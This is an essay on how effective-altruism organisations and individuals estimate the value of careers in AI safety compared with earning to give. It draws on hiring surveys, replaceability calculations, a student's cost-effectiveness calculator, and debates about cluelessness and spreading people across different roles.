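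80,000 Hours published a longer explanation in May 2019, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, and advised readers not to rely on the exact numbers when choosing a career. It thought the answers could easily be wrong because most people had spent only a couple of minutes on them. A manager can picture the gap a colleague would leave much more easily than how the team would adapt or what it could do with the money. Managers may also want their staff to look important, but they have a reason to give lower figures too, since very high ones might discourage donors.

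The figures could also be high because recruits differ so much. In an invented example, every recruit takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. A recruit who produces $150,000 of value adds a net $50,000, while one who produces $110,000 adds only $10,000. The better recruit produces 36% more but adds five times as much. An employer who thinks this way will value good staff very highly and still turn down able applicants.

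The answers also depend on how easily an organisation can raise money. One that can raise it whenever it needs to has little use for another donation, so only an enormous one would make up for losing anybody. An answer of $3 million may then mean only that an extra dollar does very little there. For someone who had planned to earn money for that organisation, the figure suggests that there are probably better places to donate, but it is a much weaker reason to work there.

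Finally, the employer has already found, tested and trained a recent recruit, and would have to do all of that again for a new one.

### The last recruit and the next applicant

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that someone already doing a job well adds $900,000 of value over three years, net of her salary. Finding and training another person would take $150,000 of senior staff time, and only half of new recruits work out. The runner-up is just as likely to work out but would produce 80% as much.

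| Whose value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person already in the job | | $900,000 |
| The next recruit, before the search | ½ × $900,000 − $150,000 | $300,000 |
| You, with an offer, compared with the runner-up | ½ × ($900,000 − $720,000) | $90,000 |
| You, before applying, with a 1% chance of an offer | 1% × $90,000 | $900 |

All four figures describe the same job. Survey respondents were asked for the figure in the first row, but readers deciding whether to apply needed the one in the last row. If the runner-up would do something useful elsewhere, a possibility the earlier replaceability formula allows for, the figures in the last two rows are a little too low.

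80,000 Hours thought the surveys were most relevant to staff who were considering leaving. Everyone else had to account for their low chance of being hired. In 2019, it estimated that the roughly 20 organisations together hired for only 20 to 40 positions a year.

Later questions were better. In 2024 the research group Rethink Priorities worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours to survey 25 people at another meeting of leaders. It asked separately about hiring the runner-up instead of the preferred candidate, leaving the post empty, and having a new person of the same ability join effective altruism.

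| Average answer | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred candidate instead of the runner-up | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| Preferred candidate instead of an empty post | $272,000 | $1.45 million |
| A similar person joining effective altruism | $2.0 million | $7.3 million |

If you have an offer and the employer has a good second choice, the first row applies. On these averages, the runner-up would provide about two thirds of the value you would.

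A commenter thought the figure in the last row was too high. If a senior recruit adds $455,000 per job, she would have to hold 16 senior jobs to add $7.3 million, which would take 160 years at ten years each. Rethink Priorities replied that it had compared the last row with the second, a comparison that implies about five jobs. This comparison is better because a new member of the community adds a whole person, and the people she beats to a job can still do something else. But the answers to each question again varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents said they felt rushed.

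### Calculating the value from first principles

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried a different method while choosing between AI safety research and starting a business to donate the profits. With help from an AI model, the student built a calculator that multiplies the risk of an AI catastrophe, the effect of research on that risk, the student's share of the research and the number of people at stake. It then works out how much it would cost to save as many lives by donating to the charities GiveWell recommends.

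| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Between the estimates of expert forecasters (0.38%) and specialists (3%) |
| Fall in that chance with each doubling of safety research | 5% | A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum |
| The student's research | 1.7 of about 15,000 researcher-years | 3.6 years of work before AGI, reduced for inexperience |
| Share of it that nobody else would have done | 30% | The student's judgement |
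| People at stake | 90 billion | Present and future people, allowing for other disasters |
| Cost of saving a life | $4,000 | GiveWell |

The student estimated that matching the value of the research would take $13.6 million in donations over the student's career. But if AGI arrives soon and goes well, it may end poverty anyway, and if it goes badly, the people a donor saves may die a few years later. The student therefore reduced the value of donations by about a quarter, which raised the total to $18.4 million, or $5.1 million a year. The student had tried to choose modest inputs, and concluded that research was better for anyone who couldn't give that much.

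Multiplying the inputs by hand gives a lower answer. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by about six in a hundred million. The 30% of that reduction that depends on the student saves about 1,660 lives, worth $6.6 million. To get roughly $13 million, you would have to credit the student with an average share of everything the field achieves over about three doublings. That overstates the student's contribution, because the 15,000th year of research adds less than the first.

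A factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. If the risk of catastrophe is ten times lower, the yearly donation falls from $5.1 million to $510,000. Counting only the eight billion people now alive reduces it slightly more, to about $450,000. If two inputs are each ten times too high, it falls to $51,000, less than half of what Jeff Kaufman used to give away each year as a software engineer. But the inputs could also be too low. In a survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was 5%, which would raise the donation to $34 million a year.

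Some of these errors will partly cancel out. Suppose the risk, the effect of research and the number of people could each be wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 54, so the yearly donation could be anywhere from under $100,000 to over $270 million. Many bankers could donate the lowest amount in that range, but very few could donate the highest.

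The comparison with GiveWell makes the figure look more decisive than it is. A banker who worries about AI can donate to AI safety instead. If it costs $150,000 a year to employ another researcher as good as the student, and 70% of the student's work would have happened anyway, the banker needs to give only $45,000 a year to match the student's contribution. The risk of catastrophe, the effect of research and the number of people at stake don't change this comparison, since they affect both options equally. It depends instead on whether the field can use donations to hire another researcher that good, which is the old question of whether it lacks people or money.

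The calculator also can't handle most careers outside research. An operations manager could enter her output as 1.2 times a researcher's if she saves her colleagues as much time as 1.2 researchers work. But a Senate adviser's work has no comparable unit, and nobody has even a rough rule for how much doubling the number of informed advisers would reduce the risk.

### An estimate with larger numbers

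The student had found only one earlier attempt, a 2022 table showing the value of a safety career under several sets of opinions. It counted far more future people and gave more optimistic results. Its author was also choosing a career and wanted to know how far their opinions would have to change before another option looked better. They concluded that safety work looked hugely valuable unless you were confident of several things at once, such as that it would almost certainly fail and that humanity would soon die out anyway.

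This table originally divided the field's chance of preventing disaster equally among its researchers. A commenter pointed out that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would, so one more adds less than an average share. The author added a correction. As with the student's calculator, it is very easy to confuse a researcher's average value with the value of adding one more, even for someone trying to estimate the latter.

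Another commenter observed that a huge absolute value was not a good reason to choose safety research over policy, grantmaking or work on pandemics, because if the future contains trillions of people, anything that might make it safer gets a huge value. The author agreed and said they had mainly compared safety work with an ordinary academic career.

Defenders of such estimates can reply that you need less precision to rank two careers than to estimate the value of either. This is true when the two estimates share their most uncertain inputs. Suppose policy work looks three times as good as fieldbuilding, and that after cancelling the shared inputs you think this ratio could be wrong by up to a factor of ten either way. Policy work would then be the better choice about four times in five, which is useful for a decision you have to make anyway. But if the two careers reduce the risk in unrelated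 ways, fewer inputs cancel, and the ranking may be almost as uncertain as the individual estimates.

### What happened to people who took the advice

A careers adviser could avoid much of this speculation by checking what its readers went on to do. 80,000 Hours made an early attempt in *How much do people pursuing earning to give actually give?* It identified 39 people who were earning to give and whose plans it had changed, then asked a random sample of ten about their donations. Random sampling helps avoid hearing only from the most generous, but ten is very few, and someone still has to judge how much of the money the donors would have given anyway.

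Donations can be measured in dollars. To compare other kinds of changes, 80,000 Hours has rated them on a numerical scale with scores such as 0.1, 1 and 10. For one user survey, it looked for people with ratings from 1 to 10, and for people with ratings of 0 or 0.1 who might deserve a 10. Team leaders also wrote personally to people their programmes had influenced, and a website banner invited everyone else. This is a sensible way to find large successes that staff might have missed, but a poor way to learn how the typical reader fared, because someone who followed the advice and regretted it is less likely to receive a personal message or answer a banner.

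The scale also depends on the same judgements as the advice. If 80,000 Hours thinks AI policy is ten times as valuable as another path, a reader who moves into AI policy gets a high rating even if the advice was wrong. A couple who were among its largest donors from 2014 to 2018 later stopped considering it for donations. One of them wrote that 80,000 Hours had clearly had a tremendous influence on effective altruists, but that influence was not the same as impact. The donor also doubted that its extra spending did any good on balance.

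80,000 Hours had received roughly £45 million by January 2026 and says it has helped 1,000 people move into work on AI risk, which comes to £45,000 each. If only one in ten of them needed its help to move, each additional person cost £450,000, still well below the $2 million at which leaders valued a new junior member in 2024. If only one in a hundred did, the cost was £4.5 million. These figures overstate the cost, since some of the money paid for work on other problems or remained unspent. Even so, whether 80,000 Hours is good value depends mainly on the share of people who needed its help, which nobody has measured.

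Training programmes have the same difficulty. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports a significant counterfactual effect in addition to its placement rate of about 80%, and says that 10% of participants from before 2025 founded AI safety organisations. Zurek warns that MATS is prestigious and may place people more successfully than other fellowships. She also notes that a programme that admits less committed people may lose more of them afterwards but have more room to change what they do.

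Suppose one programme sends 80% of its participants into AI safety, but 70% of all participants would have gone anyway. Another sends 40%, but 15% of all participants would have gone anyway. The first changes 10 careers per hundred participants and the second changes 25, so funders who reward placement rates would give the money to the wrong programme.

80,000 Hours has often published its mistakes, including those about earning to give, replaceability and talent gaps, which makes it easier to trust its account of what it believes. These admissions don't help much with measuring results, because 80,000 Hours mostly found the mistakes by rethinking its arguments, and only rarely by following up with the people who had relied on them.

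### Whose opinions are these?

All the surveys asked people who hire staff, fund organisations or give career advice. In 2018, four of the 37 respondents worked for Open Philanthropy and three for 80,000 Hours. Respondents had reasons to exaggerate the value of people like their own staff, but they had also seen how much the last recruit achieved, which few outsiders had.

In another part of the 2018 survey, the median leader thought a donation to a fund for improving the long-term future was about 17 times as effective as one to a fund for animal welfare. But when 80,000 Hours put the question to 13 effective altruists working on animal welfare or global poverty, the median rating was a third higher for the animal fund than for the long-term one. An employer's estimate of what a recruit is worth includes an opinion about which problem matters most, so a reader with different priorities can't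 simply adopt the figure.

Sharing a funder makes the opinions less independent. If every pair of answers has a correlation ρ, the average of *n* answers contains about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation is 0.5, 27 answers are about as informative as two independent ones, or about four if it is 0.2. Nobody knows the true correlation, but people who read the same articles, attend the same meetings and apply to the same funder probably share many mistakes. A survey of 100 such people would therefore be only slightly better than a survey of 27. Their answers may still be right, and a funder that wants its grants to succeed has good reason to find out what its grantees lack.

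### When the work might do harm

The student's calculator assumed that more safety research always reduces the risk. One reader replied that much past research had probably done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. The student then suggested a 90% chance that the work lowers the risk and a 10% chance that it raises it by the same amount. This would cut the value by only a fifth, from $5.1 million a year to about $4.1 million. With a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it, the value would fall to about $1 million, and with even odds it would be zero.

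Someone in a supporting job faces the same uncertainty. An operations manager helps her organisation achieve more, so if its research does harm, she does more harm the better she is at her job. She can reduce this danger by choosing the organisation carefully. The reader who raised the problem thought that people should start a career in AI safety only if they could explain why past work had gone wrong and how they would avoid repeating its mistakes. That standard is demanding for an events organiser, but she can at least ask her employer both questions.

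### What if nobody can know the long-run effects?

A job that clearly helps this year may still have unexpected effects over centuries. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that we can ignore some of these unknown effects when making decisions. For example, cycling to work instead of driving slightly changes which people meet and eventually which people are born, but you have no reason to think the result will be better or worse.

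She was more worried about choices with serious reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, which she called complex cluelessness. Fieldbuilding is a good example. A student who joins a reading group may become an excellent safety researcher or found another company that builds dangerous AI. Both have happened often enough that you can't assume they cancel out, and a small change in their relative weight can reverse the answer to whether fieldbuilding helps.

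People have to choose some career, and becoming a teacher or a banker also has unknown effects over centuries, so cluelessness is not a reason to do nothing. But this argument doesn't favour AI safety over teaching. Someone who thought all the long-run effects were completely unknowable could reasonably choose the job she would enjoy, or the one whose benefits she could see.

The 2022 table's author argued that extinction is easier to judge than most outcomes, because very few later benefits could make up for it. This is plausible, but even if we know we should prevent a catastrophe, we may still be clueless about whether a particular job helps to do so. A safety test that a company must pass leads fairly directly to a safer model, whereas a university group's effect on the world's safety depends on thousands of other people's decisions.

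### Advice that keeps changing

The swings between asking for money and asking for people give readers a reason to doubt the advisers' next recommendations. Demand for individual skills has changed even faster. In 2016 effective altruist organisations wanted web developers and engineers, but a year later they hardly mentioned them. Operations ranked behind several other skills in 2017 and first in 2018. 80,000 Hours then concluded that the community's main needs seemed stable enough for these skills to be valuable in the long run, but by the following summer operations had dropped to sixth.

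Advisers may change their minds because they have learned something or because their advice worked, as it partly did with operations. Both are good reasons to change advice, but they are little comfort to someone who arrived after the shortage had ended.

Other parts of the rankings have changed much less. Leaders put management and government expertise near the top in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and rated both highly again in 2024. Philosophy came last in the first two surveys and again in 2024. The rankings have therefore been more reliable than the dollar values, at least at the top and bottom. Some of this stability may come from shared assumptions, since the respondents had overlapping backgrounds. Still, learning a general skill such as managing people is safer than learning a speciality that is in demand this year, because many employers outside AI safety will also pay for general skills.

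### Is a mix of careers like an index fund?

Spreading people across many careers seems natural if nobody can tell which one is best. One fieldbuilder who had moved from technical research to running programmes compared everyone working on AI safety to an index fund in which each career is a share, and argued that taking an unusual job diversifies the fund and raises its expected return.

An index fund's expected return is the average of its shares' expected returns, weighted by how much money is in each. Buying more kinds of shares makes a disastrous year less likely but does not raise the average. Similarly, suppose 100 people could each produce 10 units in research or 6 in running programmes. They would produce 1,000 units if they all did research, but only 800 if half of them ran programmes instead.

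Spreading people across roles can raise total output if each additional person in a role adds less than the one before. Suppose *n* researchers produce 100√*n* units and *m* programme managers produce 60√*m*. A hundred researchers produce 1,000 units, an even split produces about 1,131, and the best split, 74 researchers and 26 managers, produces about 1,166. The gain comes from moving people out of a crowded role. Always sending the next person where they would add most leads to the same best split, so this is the same argument as the one about marginal value. If programme management were the crowded role, that argument would favour research.

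The fieldbuilder also thought that unusual careers would increase the fund's variance, although the usual reason for buying an index fund is to reduce it. More variance can help if people can abandon the failures, as investors in start-ups do. Suppose a researcher would produce 10 units a year for five years, or 50 in total. She could instead spend the first year testing an unusual project that has a 10% chance of producing 100 units a year for the remaining four years, and otherwise produces nothing. Her expected total is 76 units if she can return to research when the project fails, but only 40 if she has to stay with it.

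So it makes sense to try an unusual role when people can find out quickly whether they are good at it and leave if they aren't. With only two years left, though, she could expect 19 units from the test and 20 from staying in research. If Rodriguez is right about how soon the important decisions will be made, there is little time to experiment.

Spreading people across different approaches can also protect a field from a shared mistake. Suppose half the field is enough to give an approach a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and doubling its staff would add nothing. Splitting the field between two such approaches raises the chance to 19% if they are independent. The benefit shrinks if both would fail for the same reason, such as AGI arriving before either is ready.

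*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* applies diversification to individuals as well. It argues that nobody knows how effective direct safety work is, so people early in their careers should consider earning to give or "meta" work, which supports other people's efforts to do good. A donor can divide her money among AI, pandemics and malaria and change the shares every year, but an employee can't do this with a single job. However, a community can have a good mix even if every member specialises, and if all its members hedged by becoming donors or advisers, nobody would be left to do the direct work.
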